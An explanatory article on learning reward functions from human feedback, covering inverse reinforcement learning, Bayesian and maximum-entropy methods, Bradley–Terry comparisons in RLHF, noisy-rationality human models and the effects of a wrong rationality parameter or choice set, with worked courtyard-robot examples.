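# Learning reward functions from human feedback: suboptimal demonstrations, active queries and their known limits

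## The problem of inferring a reward function from a person

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that aims to infer what a person wants from their behaviour or their answers to questions. It represents those preferences as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state or step of a task, with higher totals for outcomes the person prefers. A machine can then act to maximise the total. The field began as a reversal of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. When the data are recordings of a person doing the task, researchers call the problem inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

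Researchers infer reward functions from people because people are bad at writing them by hand. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) illustrates this with highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, distance from the kerb and pedestrians, speed, and perhaps a mild preference for the middle lane, and a reward function has to give each an exact weight. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but they did not believe they could specify those weights with confidence. They reported that, in practice, engineers adjust the weights until the behaviour looks right.

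### A robot in a courtyard

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a courtyard of six squares, arranged in two rows of three. It starts at the gate in the bottom left corner. The door is in the bottom right corner, and a flower bed fills the square between them. The top row is plain paving.

The robot's square is its *state*, and its *actions* are moves up, down, left and right. A *policy* specifies which action the robot takes in each state, or the probability of each action ("from the gate, go up" is one line of a policy). A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one trip. In this example, the reward function gives 10 for reaching the door, −3 for entering the flower bed, and 0 for everything else. The trip ends when the robot reaches the door.

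The *return* is the sum of rewards along a trajectory, usually with a *discount*. A reward that arrives after t moves is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the straight route earns 0.9 × (−3) + 0.81 × 10 = 5.40. The route round by the paving takes four moves and earns 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56, so the detour that spares the flowers is better. Lowering γ to 0.7 discounts later rewards more heavily and reverses the order. *Regret* is the difference between the best available return and the return a policy earns.

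| Route | Moves | Return, γ = 0.9 | Regret, γ = 0.9 | Return, γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the flower bed | 2 | 5.40 | 1.16 | 2.80 |
| Round by the paving | 4 | 6.56 | 0 | 2.40 |
| Round by the paving, after going back once to the gate | 6 | 5.31 | 1.25 | 1.18 |

If the wheels sometimes slip, the same action can lead to different squares, and return and regret become averages over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The standard formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the reward function and the discount.

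Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose to evaluate a learned reward function by the difference in value between the expert's policy and the learned one, measured with the true reward function. This is approximately regret when the expert is close to optimal. They rejected comparing the learned rewards directly with the true ones, because quite different rewards can produce identical behaviour. They also rejected counting the states in which the two policies differ, because a single state can matter a great deal. In the courtyard, for example, one different choice at the gate lowers the value by 1.16. An experimenter can compute the difference in value only when the true reward function is available, which it isn't with real people.

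### Behaviour in, reward function out

Arora and Doshi define the inverse problem as finding the reward function that best explains a set of expert trajectories in a Markov decision process whose reward function is unknown.

Suppose a person steers the robot across the courtyard once, taking the paved route around the flowers. The learner already knows that the door is worth 10 and has to infer only f, the penalty for flowers. If the person always takes the best route, the value of the paved route, 6.56, must be at least the value of the route through the flowers, 8.10 − 0.9f, so f is at least 1.71. This one trip gives no other information about f, because a penalty of 3 and a penalty of 300 explain it equally well.

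The obvious alternative to inferring a reward function is to copy the person's behaviour. *Behaviour cloning* does this by using supervised learning to fit a policy to recorded state-action pairs. It doesn't require a theory of why the person acted as they did, so inferring a reward is worth the extra work only if it has advantages over copying.

The main reason to learn a reward function instead of copying a policy is that rewards transfer better when the environment changes. If a gardener moves the flower bed to the middle of the top row, the copied policy still sends the robot up and around, now through the flowers, for a return of 4.13. A robot that has learned "door good, flowers bad" can plan again, cross directly and get 8.10. Abbeel and Ng wrote that all of RL presupposes that the reward function is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". But the reward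 function only transfers here if it attaches the penalty to flowers. A function that attached −3 to the bottom middle square would have explained the original trip just as well, but it would be worthless once the flowers moved.

People also make mistakes, and a clone repeats them. In the last route in the table, someone sets off, goes back to the gate and sets off again. An algorithm that treats this trip as a clumsy attempt to reach the door without trampling anything can plan the four-move route and score 1.25 higher than the person. But the trajectory doesn't show whether the person returned to the gate by mistake or because they like being there.

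*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives a statistical argument against cloning, based on a 2011 theorem by Ross and colleagues. A clone may err only rarely, at some rate ε, in the states the expert visited. But one slip puts it in a state the expert never visited, where it errs more often. Over T steps, the bound on expected mistakes grows as T²ε. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the bound is 100, or a mistake at every step; without compounding it would be 1. The same 2011 work reduces this growth to Tε without using a reward function, by letting the learner act and having the expert supply the right action in whatever states the learner reaches. The theorem therefore supports practice in the environment, or in a model of it, more than it supports learning a reward function. Standard IRL methods include such practice,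 but so do some methods of pure imitation.

### From optimal experts to comparisons

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem of determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Arora and Doshi note that Russell was partly interested in computational models of human and animal behaviour, where the reward function is unknown. They also trace the argument about transfer to Russell's abstract.

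Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) presented the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and characterised every reward function consistent with it. Two of their three algorithms need the expert's whole policy; the third needs only a finite set of trajectories, which is what one has in practice. Since many reward functions always fit (one that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal), they used linear programming to find the function that most sharply separated the observed policy from other policies. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer by Jordan Alexander, they listed suboptimal behaviour among the important problems left for later work.

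Abbeel and Ng looked for a policy that does about as well as the expert under the true reward function, without trying to recover that function. Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features*, such as "on flowers" and "at the door". Each policy collects a discounted total of each feature. The straight route through the courtyard collects 0.9 of flowers and 0.81 of door, and the paved route collects 0 and 0.656. Multiplying these totals by the weights −3 and 10 and adding the results gives the returns in the table. So a policy with the same feature totals as the expert earns the same return, whatever the weights are.

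The algorithm closes in on those totals step by step:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy.
2. Find the weights, within a fixed overall size, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below a chosen tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a bounded number of rounds, and that a suitable random mixture of the collected policies then comes within ε of the expert's return. The number of demonstrations sufficient for this grows slightly faster than the number of features and does not depend on the number of states. But because the mixture matches the expert's feature totals, its return also reflects the expert's mistakes and can't exceed the expert's by more than ε.

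Their experiments were small. On simulated grids of 128 by 128 squares, where a move failed 30 per cent of the time, the method approached the expert's return with far fewer demonstrations than three forms of copying. The set-up favoured the method, because the features divided the grid into exactly the blocks in which the experimenters had placed the rewards, and the simplest form of copying moved at random wherever it had no recorded action. In the second experiment, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including "nice" and "nasty", which meant hitting as many cars as possible. The learned weight on collisions was −0.077 for the nice style and +0.234 for the nasty one. The learned policies appeared to reproduce every style when judged by eye, which was the only way to assess them because no true reward function existed.

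Learning from comparisons developed alongside this work. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, treat a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues as its foundation. In that method, an annotator picks the better of two short segments of behaviour, a neural network learns to score the preferred segments higher, and an RL algorithm trains a policy on the scores. The 2017 team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, applied it to Atari games and to simulated robots, one of which learned to do a backflip. Almost anyone can tell a good backflip from a bad one, even though hardly anyone could demonstrate one by controlling a simulated robot's joints.

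### Two kinds of evidence and the assumption behind both

That difference in what the person must be able to do is the main reason for collecting answers instead of demonstrations. It applies to text as well as to backflips. Sun and van der Schaar observe that annotators are often better at choosing between two responses than at writing a good one, and that writing good responses at scale is prohibitively expensive. A comparison can also concern behaviour that no person has produced, and the algorithm can choose which comparison to ask for.

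However, a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, whereas two minutes of driving gave Abbeel and Ng 1,200 recorded samples. The choice can also be hard to interpret. Torne and colleagues describe a comparison in which one trajectory is faster and the other is safer. The person has to combine both considerations into a single answer, and the learner can't tell from that answer which one decided it.

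Neither kind of data constrains a reward function without an assumption about how the person behaves. In the courtyard, the inference that f is at least 1.71 depended on both the trajectory and the assumption that the person always takes the best route. If the person had instead answered that the paved route was better, the same inequality would have followed only on the assumption that people give correct answers. If the person thinks the robot can't cross soil, the trip is no evidence about f. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, values below 1.71 become less likely but are not ruled out.

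Every method therefore needs a *human model*, an assumed link from a person's reward function to their behaviour or answers. Some papers call it a behavioural model or a planner. The usual choice is noisy rationality, in which people are exponentially more likely to choose better options. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) write that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. They expect every human model to be wrong to some degree.

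How much a false reward function matters depends on its use. Skalse and Abate point out that it is acceptable to someone who uses IRL for imitation, provided the imitation is good, but not to someone who wants to know what a person is trying to achieve. Transfer to a new environment also falls under the stricter use, since a reward function that only reproduces old behaviour is not guaranteed to produce the right behaviour in a rearranged courtyard.

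### Present uses

The best-known use of reward learning is training language models after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and each transition appends that token to the text. Everything is known except the reward. A rule can check the result for some problems in mathematics and programming, but no rule can check whether an answer is helpful or a summary is good.

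Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard procedure, RLHF, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The model first learns to imitate answers written by people. Annotators then compare pairs of its answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Finally, an RL algorithm trains the original model to increase its expected score, with a penalty for moving far from its behaviour after imitation. Many versions treat a whole answer as a single action, so the trajectory has only one step. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Sun and van der Schaar count both methods as IRL because they infer an objective from human feedback.

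In robotics the data are more varied. Torne and colleagues still ask people to compare two trajectories, but let them name the criteria, such as speed, carefulness or quality of placement, and answer separately for each. On four real and two simulated tasks, including folding shorts and setting a table, this method beat training on success labels alone and training on single overall comparisons by 38 percentage points.

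Other projects aim for one reward model that serves many robots and tasks, and they need much less human input. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains its model on more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, including failures. Its comparisons need no annotator because the training program generates them. It pairs a successful attempt with a failed one, a trajectory with one that belongs to a different instruction, or a video with a copy that runs partly backwards. For expert demonstrations, it also uses a crude human model, which assumes that progress rises evenly with time and therefore counts a pause as progress. In tests on real robots, the resulting rewards gave success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative.

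*RoboReward* (2026) uses a vision-language model, a network that takes in both images and text, to score whole episodes across many robots. *Dream2Reward* (2026) learns from successful demonstrations alone and scores each step by how well it matches the change that a successful attempt would produce. *SPEAR* (2026) still learns from comparisons, but a vision-language model supplies the preferences instead of a person. It then fits a reward function to them with the Bradley–Terry model, the 1952 formula for paired comparisons that Liu and colleagues describe for human annotators.

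## Noisy rationality, the usual assumption about human choice

The Bradley–Terry formula in SPEAR is a special case of noisy rationality, which gives each option open to a person this probability of being chosen:

P(option) = exp(β × value of that option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

Many papers call this Boltzmann rationality, because physicists use the same formula for the probability that a particle has a given energy. When the rationality parameter β is 0, every option is equally likely, and as β grows the person comes closer to always picking the best option. In the courtyard, the paved route has a return of 6.56 and the route through the flowers 5.40. A person takes the paved route with probability 0.53 at β = 0.1, 0.76 at β = 1 and 0.997 at β = 5.

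So people in this model make mistakes, but rarely ones that lose much reward. Their choice probabilities depend only on differences in value, so adding 100 to the value of both routes doesn't change them. Doubling every reward while halving β doesn't change them either, so choices alone can't distinguish a person who cares a lot from one who chooses carefully. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) describes a scheme for collecting honest comparisons that has this limitation. When β is unknown, the procedure first recovers only the product of β and the person's cost parameters.

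The formula comes from mathematical psychology. Under Luce's axiom of choice, the probability of choosing an option is its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the available options (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020, *LESS is More*). Taking desirability to be the exponential of reward gives the formula above.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula another way. They assume that a person's choices fall short of the best option by an average of ε. Many patterns of choice have that average, and the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most spread-out, follows the same formula, with exactly one β for each ε. (In the courtyard, β = 1 corresponds to an average shortfall of 0.28.) This is a good argument for using the formula when a modeller knows only the size of a person's average shortfall, but it isn't evidence that real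 mistakes follow the pattern. The formula also doesn't describe someone who is still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) covers that case by adding a separate assumption, that the person's estimates of value converge on the truth.

### From choices back to values

Suppose a person takes a fast route rather than a scenic one. Hypothesis 1 is that the fast route is worth 2 to them and the scenic route 0. Hypothesis 2 is that the fast route is worth 0 and the scenic route 1. The learner considers the two hypotheses equally likely at first and assumes β = 1.

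The person would choose the fast route with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88 under hypothesis 1 and 1/(1 + e) = 0.27 under hypothesis 2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of hypothesis 1 after one fast choice is 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27) = 0.77, and a second fast choice raises it to 0.91. With β = 0.1, the probabilities of a fast choice under the two hypotheses are 0.55 and 0.48, so one fast choice raises the probability of hypothesis 1 only to 0.54.

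| Observed choices | Probability of hypothesis 1, β = 1 | Probability of hypothesis 1, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One fast | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Two fast | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| One fast, one scenic | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| One scenic | 0.14 | 0.46 |

If the learner assumed that people choose perfectly, one fast trip and one scenic trip would rule out both hypotheses. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, the same two trips favour hypothesis 2, because the person's mistake loses them 1 unit of reward under hypothesis 2 and 2 units under hypothesis 1.

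Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended this calculation to tasks with many steps:

1. Choose a prior, which assigns a probability to every reward function before any behaviour comes in. It can be uniform, or it can favour reward functions in which most states hardly matter.
2. For a candidate reward function, compute the value of each action in each state. This is the return expected from taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards.
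3. Put those values into the formula to get the probability of each observed action, and multiply the probabilities together.
4. Multiply the result by the prior, and rescale so that the probabilities of all reward functions sum to 1. This is the posterior.

The multiplication in step 3 assumes that the person follows one fixed policy throughout and isn't exploring.

These steps can't be run for every possible reward function, so Ramachandran and Amir's program takes a random walk among them. It proposes a small change to the current rewards and accepts or rejects it based on the ratio of the new rewards' posterior probability to that of the current ones. In the long run, the walk visits each region of reward functions in proportion to its posterior probability. Most small changes don't alter the optimal policy, so the program recomputes the policy only when some action becomes better than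 the current best one.

The published formula absorbs the denominator of the choice rule into a constant, although the denominator differs between reward functions. In the two-route example, this shortcut would give 0.88 after one fast choice instead of 0.77. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) write the denominator out in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

The robot must still choose a single policy based on the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the optimal policy for the average reward function, weighted by the posterior. After one fast and one scenic trip, with β = 1, the fast route has an average value of 0.70 and the scenic route 0.65. The robot should therefore take the fast route even though hypothesis 2 is more probable, because the difference in value between the routes is larger under hypothesis 1.

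They tested the method on random tasks with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated demonstrator had stopped learning shortly before reaching the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method produced substantially smaller errors in both the rewards and the resulting policies than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. The second demonstrator's mistakes came from limited planning rather than random slips, so this is some evidence that the formula can help even when it misdescribes how the demonstrator makes mistakes.

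For years Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) suited only small problems, because each new candidate reward function can require planning the whole task again. Bajgar and colleagues avoid this by learning a probability distribution over the values of actions and then computing rewards from those values in one step. Their method is the first of this kind to train from raw pixels, on two Atari games. They still model human choice with the "standard Boltzmann rationality model".

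### Maximum entropy over whole routes

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues arrived at noisy rationality from a different problem in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). Abbeel and Ng's method matches the expert's feature totals, but when demonstrations are imperfect, many mixtures of policies have the same totals. Ziebart and colleagues choose the highest-entropy probability distribution over complete paths that matches the expert's totals. In a task without random transitions, a path's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its reward. This is the noisy-rationality formula with whole paths as the options and β absorbed into the reward weights. For tasks with random transitions, they use an approximation.

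The algorithm finds the weights by repeated correction:

1. Average the feature totals of the demonstrated paths (miles of motorway, number of left turns).
2. Start from some set of weights. Work backwards from the end of the task to get the probability of each action in each state, then forwards from the start to get the expected number of visits to each state.
3. Add up the features that those visits would collect.
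4. Raise the weight of every feature that the demonstrators collected more of than predicted, and lower the weight of every feature they collected less of.
5. Return to step 2 with the new weights, and stop when the totals match.

Step 4 adjusts the weights to make the demonstrations more probable. In tasks without random transitions, every local maximum is also a global maximum, so the search can't get stuck at a worse solution. Suppose a person takes the fast route on three trips out of four. The learned weights then make the fast route worth ln 3 ≈ 1.10 more than the scenic one, which makes it three times as likely. If the person took the fast route every time, this gap would grow without limit, so practical versions keep the weights from growing too large. The method produces one reward function, whereas Bayesian IRL assigns a probability to each possible reward function.

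The two methods also differ in the options a person chooses between. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. If the person chooses among whole paths, each has probability 1/3. If the person chooses at each junction, as Ramachandran and Amir assume, the separate path has probability 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each. The junction-by-junction model therefore gives higher probability to paths with fewer branches, and the best policy is not always the most probable one.

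Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, on a road network of more than 300,000 segments. They trained each model on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the remaining 7,403 from their start and destination. The maximum-entropy model's most likely path covered 78.8% of the distance actually driven, against 77.3% for the junction-by-junction model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The advantage over the junction-by-junction model is statistically significant but small. Most of the improvement over the fastest-route prediction came from learning drivers' preferences, which both models do.

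### Comparisons

With only two options, A and B, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry rule:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β × r(A)) ÷ [exp(β × r(A)) + exp(β × r(B))]

Here r is the reward of a whole trajectory or answer. If the learner asks the person in the example which route they prefer, and the person names the fast one, the calculation is the same and again gives 0.77.

Language-model training usually leaves β out, which sets it to 1. The standard algorithm, described in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025), fits the reward function that makes the annotators' recorded choices most probable, with a small penalty on large rewards. If all the comparisons come from one annotator who follows the rule, the fit without the penalty converges to that annotator's rewards, up to an added constant, as the number of comparisons grows.

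This fails with several annotators. Procaccia and colleagues proved that no algorithm can reliably recover the average of two annotators' reward functions from pooled comparisons of two answers, even with unlimited data. For example, suppose one annotator prefers the second answer by 1 and the other prefers the first by 10. Together they choose the first answer 63% of the time. A single Bradley–Terry model fits this with a difference of 0.55, but the average difference is 4.5. If the second annotator preferred the first answer by 100, the average would be 49.5, but the pooled choices and the fitted difference would hardly change, because that annotator already chooses the first answer almost every time.

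### Corrections, instructions and the off switch

Jeon and colleagues extended the formula beyond demonstrations and comparisons by treating any informative human behaviour as a *reward-rational choice*. This requires specifying the set of options the person chose from, which may never have been stated, and a *grounding function*, which maps each option to a trajectory, or a distribution over trajectories, so that the reward function can score it.

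| What the person does | The options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | The two on display | Itself |
| Demonstrates the task | Every trajectory they could have produced | Itself |
| Pushes a robot arm | Every possible push | The arm's planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Switching off, or doing nothing | Staying put from now on, or carrying on as planned |
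| Gives an instruction | Every instruction they might have given | All the trajectories consistent with it, equally likely |
| Rewards or punishes | Reward, or punishment | What the robot did, or what the person had expected it to do |
| Leaves a room in some state | Every state the room could be in | The past behaviour that could have led there |

Suppose the courtyard robot is about to leave the gate for the flower bed and its owner switches it off. Staying at the gate returns 0, while carrying on returns 8.10 − 0.9f, where f is the penalty for flowers. A perfectly rational owner would switch the robot off only if f were at least 9, a much higher lower bound than the 1.71 from the demonstration. A noisily rational owner with β = 1 could also switch it off when f = 3, but with a probability of only 0.0045.

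But that inference depends entirely on the list of options. If the owner switched the robot off to carry it round to the paving, f only needs to be about 2. Papers also disagree about what belongs on the list. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) treats an emergency stop as a choice among all the moments when the person could have pressed the button. Jeon and colleagues note that an unspoken set of options lets the learner benefit from all the alternatives the person rejected, but acknowledge that the learner may have the set wrong.

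When the learner receives several kinds of feedback, it multiplies their probabilities together, with a separate β for each kind. Jeon and colleagues point out that people also choose which kind of feedback to give, and the learner can use that choice as evidence. For example, an owner who reaches for the off switch has chosen it over a gentle push. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) still uses this framework to describe six kinds of feedback, including ratings and corrections.

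### Near-duplicate options

If there are two equally good routes around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right, noisy rationality gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding two more routes on the right that hardly differ from the first lowers the left route's probability to 0.25, although nobody has a new reason to avoid it.

Bobu and colleagues tested this on 80 people recruited online, three of whom failed an attention check. One group chose between one good route on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% went left. The other group, of 37 people, saw the same left route and three similar routes on the right. Given the first group's choices, noisy rationality predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, but 41% did. Bobu and colleagues' alternative, LESS, divides each option's weight by the density of similar options around it, and predicts 47.5%. The result is closer to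 LESS's prediction, but with 37 people it is only enough to reject the standard formula for this task, not to establish LESS.

Duplicates also distort what a learner infers. If the two-route example had a second fast route that was practically the same as the first, one fast choice would give hypothesis 1 a probability of 0.69 instead of 0.77. With a hundred nearly identical fast routes, the probability would be 0.51, so the learner would infer almost nothing from the same behaviour. When a demonstration has few similar alternatives, the learner instead draws too strong a conclusion from it.

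This is a practical problem because a robot arm's possible movements form a continuum, so programs can only estimate the denominator from a sample. In a second study, 12 people guided a seven-jointed arm carrying a coffee mug. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent results than the standard formula across different samples of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, but the difference disappeared at 300. When Bobu and colleagues pooled all 12 demonstrations, LESS was less consistent than the standard formula. They could measure only consistency, since nobody knew the participants' true reward functions. LESS also needs someone to decide which features make two trajectories similar.

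A comparison has only two options in its denominator, so duplicates can't distort a single comparison, but they can affect the learned rewards by changing the makeup of the dataset. Procaccia and colleagues build on an earlier finding that the standard algorithm ranks answers by their average win rate against everything else in the data. When annotators disagree, adding near-copies of one answer shifts those averages and can substantially change the learned rewards. To prevent this, they give less weight to answers that resemble others, and they proved that this keeps the rewards stable. In a test with language models as annotators, near-copies shifted the standard algorithm's output significantly more than the weighted version's. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that exact copies are easier to handle because engineers can often merge them before training.

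### A wrong β

Ghosal and colleagues report that earlier work usually set β to 1 or some other fixed value for every kind of feedback. They found that setting it too high does more damage than setting it too low. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function remains among the best explanations whatever β the learner assumes. If the person does make a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

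Suppose hypothesis 1 is true and the person takes the scenic route by accident. A learner that assumes β = 0.1 still gives hypothesis 1 a probability of 0.46, compared with 0.14 for β = 1 and about two in a billion for β = 10. But a lower β also makes learning slower. Raising the probability of hypothesis 1 above 0.9 takes two choices of the fast route in a row with β = 1 and sixteen with β = 0.1.

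The choice of β matters more when a learner combines kinds of feedback. With one kind, a wrong β may only stretch or shrink the learned reward function, which leaves the best policy unchanged. With two kinds, the ratio between their βs determines how much weight each gets. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person with β = 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops. A learner that used β = 1 throughout gave the noisy demonstrations too much weight and the reliable comparisons too little. It also chose which feedback to request, and in this simulation the wrong β did more harm by leading it to request the wrong feedback than by making it misinterpret the answers. Misinterpretation did more harm in another simulation, where demonstrations were the most reliable feedback and β = 1 overstated the reliability of every kind.

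Even when β is the same for every kind of feedback, its size affects which kind is more informative. Demonstrations are more informative than comparisons when β is high, because the person has picked one trajectory out of all possible ones. When β is low, the person chooses erratically and will often pick something uninformative from such a large set. Comparisons are then more informative because they can leave out the uninformative options.

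Ghosal and colleagues estimate β by giving people a known reward function to pursue and measuring how well they do. In a study with seven users, the controls for demonstrations were deliberately difficult. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made no difference to learning from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner chose which of the two types of feedback to request. Seven people on a small grid is weak evidence, and the method assumes that people can adopt someone else's goals on request. Fitting β also doesn't correct systematic errors. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that none of four fixed values of β made learning succeed when three quarters of the simulated answers were biased.

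### A wrong set of options

Skalse and Abate have proved general theorems about wrong human models, but reward-rational choice is prone to one specific error, which is misjudging the options a person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its flashy wrapping. A cheaper, larger packet is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

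A mistake of this kind can reverse the learner's conclusion. Suppose a person either dislikes flowers, with each bed crossed worth −1, or likes them, with each worth +1. The learner starts by treating the two as equally likely, and β = 1. Building work has closed the paved route, so every way to the door crosses one bed or two. The person crosses one. A learner that knows the true options gives "dislikes flowers" a probability of 0.73. A learner that assumes the choice was between the one-bed route and the paved route gives "likes flowers" a probability of 0.73. More data makes this error worse, and after ten such trips the wrong answer has a probability of 0.99995. A learner that assumes all three routes were open stays at 0.50 however many such trips it observes.

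Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations on grids with lava, a goal and a penalty or bonus for each step. They measured regret against what the learner would have achieved if it had known the person's real options. When the best route was available to the person and the learner's set only partly overlapped with the person's, average regret was −0.001. When the learner's set contained all the person's options plus a better one that the person lacked, it was 0.228. When the learner's set included that better option but also omitted some of the person's real ones, it was 2.059. Only in this last case could the person's choice be the worst option in the learner's set, which pushes the inference directly away from the true reward function. A few cases of very high regret (the worst was 24.7) account for the 2.059 average, and the median in every group was 0.

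They also proved that a wrong set can be harmless on average. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either set, and each pairing of true and assumed sets is as likely as its reverse. Swapping the two sets then reverses the sign of the regret, so the expected regret is zero. But nothing makes real errors balance out this way. A person may overlook an item on a shelf that the robot assumes they considered, and the opposite mistake need not be equally likely.

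Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a larger set of options. The flower example supports this, since learning nothing is better than learning the opposite. But the robot's set was already too large in the peanut example, and also in their simulation of a person who considered only routes that end at the goal, where regret was 0.666. A larger set also makes it harder to detect that the set is wrong. When a person does something outside the set, the learner has proof of the error and can fall back on a safe policy, but this happens less often when the set is larger.

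## What perfect data would leave undetermined

Suppose that the human model is exactly right, β included, and that the data are unlimited. *Identifiability* is the question of whether such data would single out one reward function. They rarely do, so the practical question is whether the reward functions that remain would lead a robot to behave differently. (A learner that must also work out how the person errs faces a further ambiguity, which a later section covers.)

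The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which, as Ng and Russell noted, makes every policy optimal. They also proved that a policy is optimal exactly when the rewards satisfy a list of linear inequalities, which require the observed action in each state to be worth at least as much as every alternative. A reward of zero satisfies all of them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) explains that observing more optimal behaviour never rules out zero reward. An indifferent person may act exactly like someone with strong preferences, so an algorithm that always recognised indifference would sometimes misjudge the person with preferences.

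### Changes that don't affect the ranking of policies

Less extreme changes to a reward function can also go unnoticed. *Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. *Potential shaping* gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and replaces the reward R for moving from s to the next state s′ with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the state that ends a task has potential 0. *Redistribution* applies when an action can have several outcomes. It moves reward from one outcome to another while keeping the action's average the same. If a move succeeds 80% of the time and slips 20% of the time, a reward of 1 for either outcome has the same average as 0 for success and 5 for a slip.

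Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment if and only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

This example of shaping has three states: a gate, a bench and a door, where the trip ends. From the gate, a person can go straight to the door, go to the bench and then the door, or stay put. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potentials are 3 for the gate, 10 for the bench and 0 for the door.

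| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gate to door | 4 | 4 + 0 − 3 = 1 |
| Gate to bench | 0 | 0 + 9 − 3 = 6 |
| Bench to door | 5 | 5 + 0 − 10 = −5 |
| Staying at the gate | 0 | 0 + 2.7 − 3 = −0.3 |

| Policy | Original return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| By way of the bench | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Straight to the door | 4 | 1 |
| Stay at the gate for ever | 0 | −3 |

Moving from the bench to the door used to have the highest reward and now has a negative one, yet every policy's return has fallen by exactly 3, the potential of the gate, where the person starts. Each later state's potential is added when the person arrives and subtracted when they leave, so these potentials cancel and only the starting state's remains.

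Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping if the task never ends, but it can change the ranking if the task does end. Subtracting 2 from the reward for every move in the courtyard would put the straight route through the flowers ahead of the paved one, with a total of 1.60 against −0.32.

### What each kind of data settles

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains ambiguous under the common kinds of data. For optimal behaviour, they consider a demonstrator who takes each of the tied best actions some of the time. If this demonstrator ever avoids an action, the reward function can't be zero everywhere, because then all actions would tie. But the demonstrations show only which actions are best, not how much worse the others are. Someone who always goes by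 way of the bench might value the direct route at 4 or at −400. The learner can therefore compute a best policy for this environment but can't rank the rest. Skalse and Abate show that if the demonstrator settles on one of several tied actions, even the set of best policies remains ambiguous.

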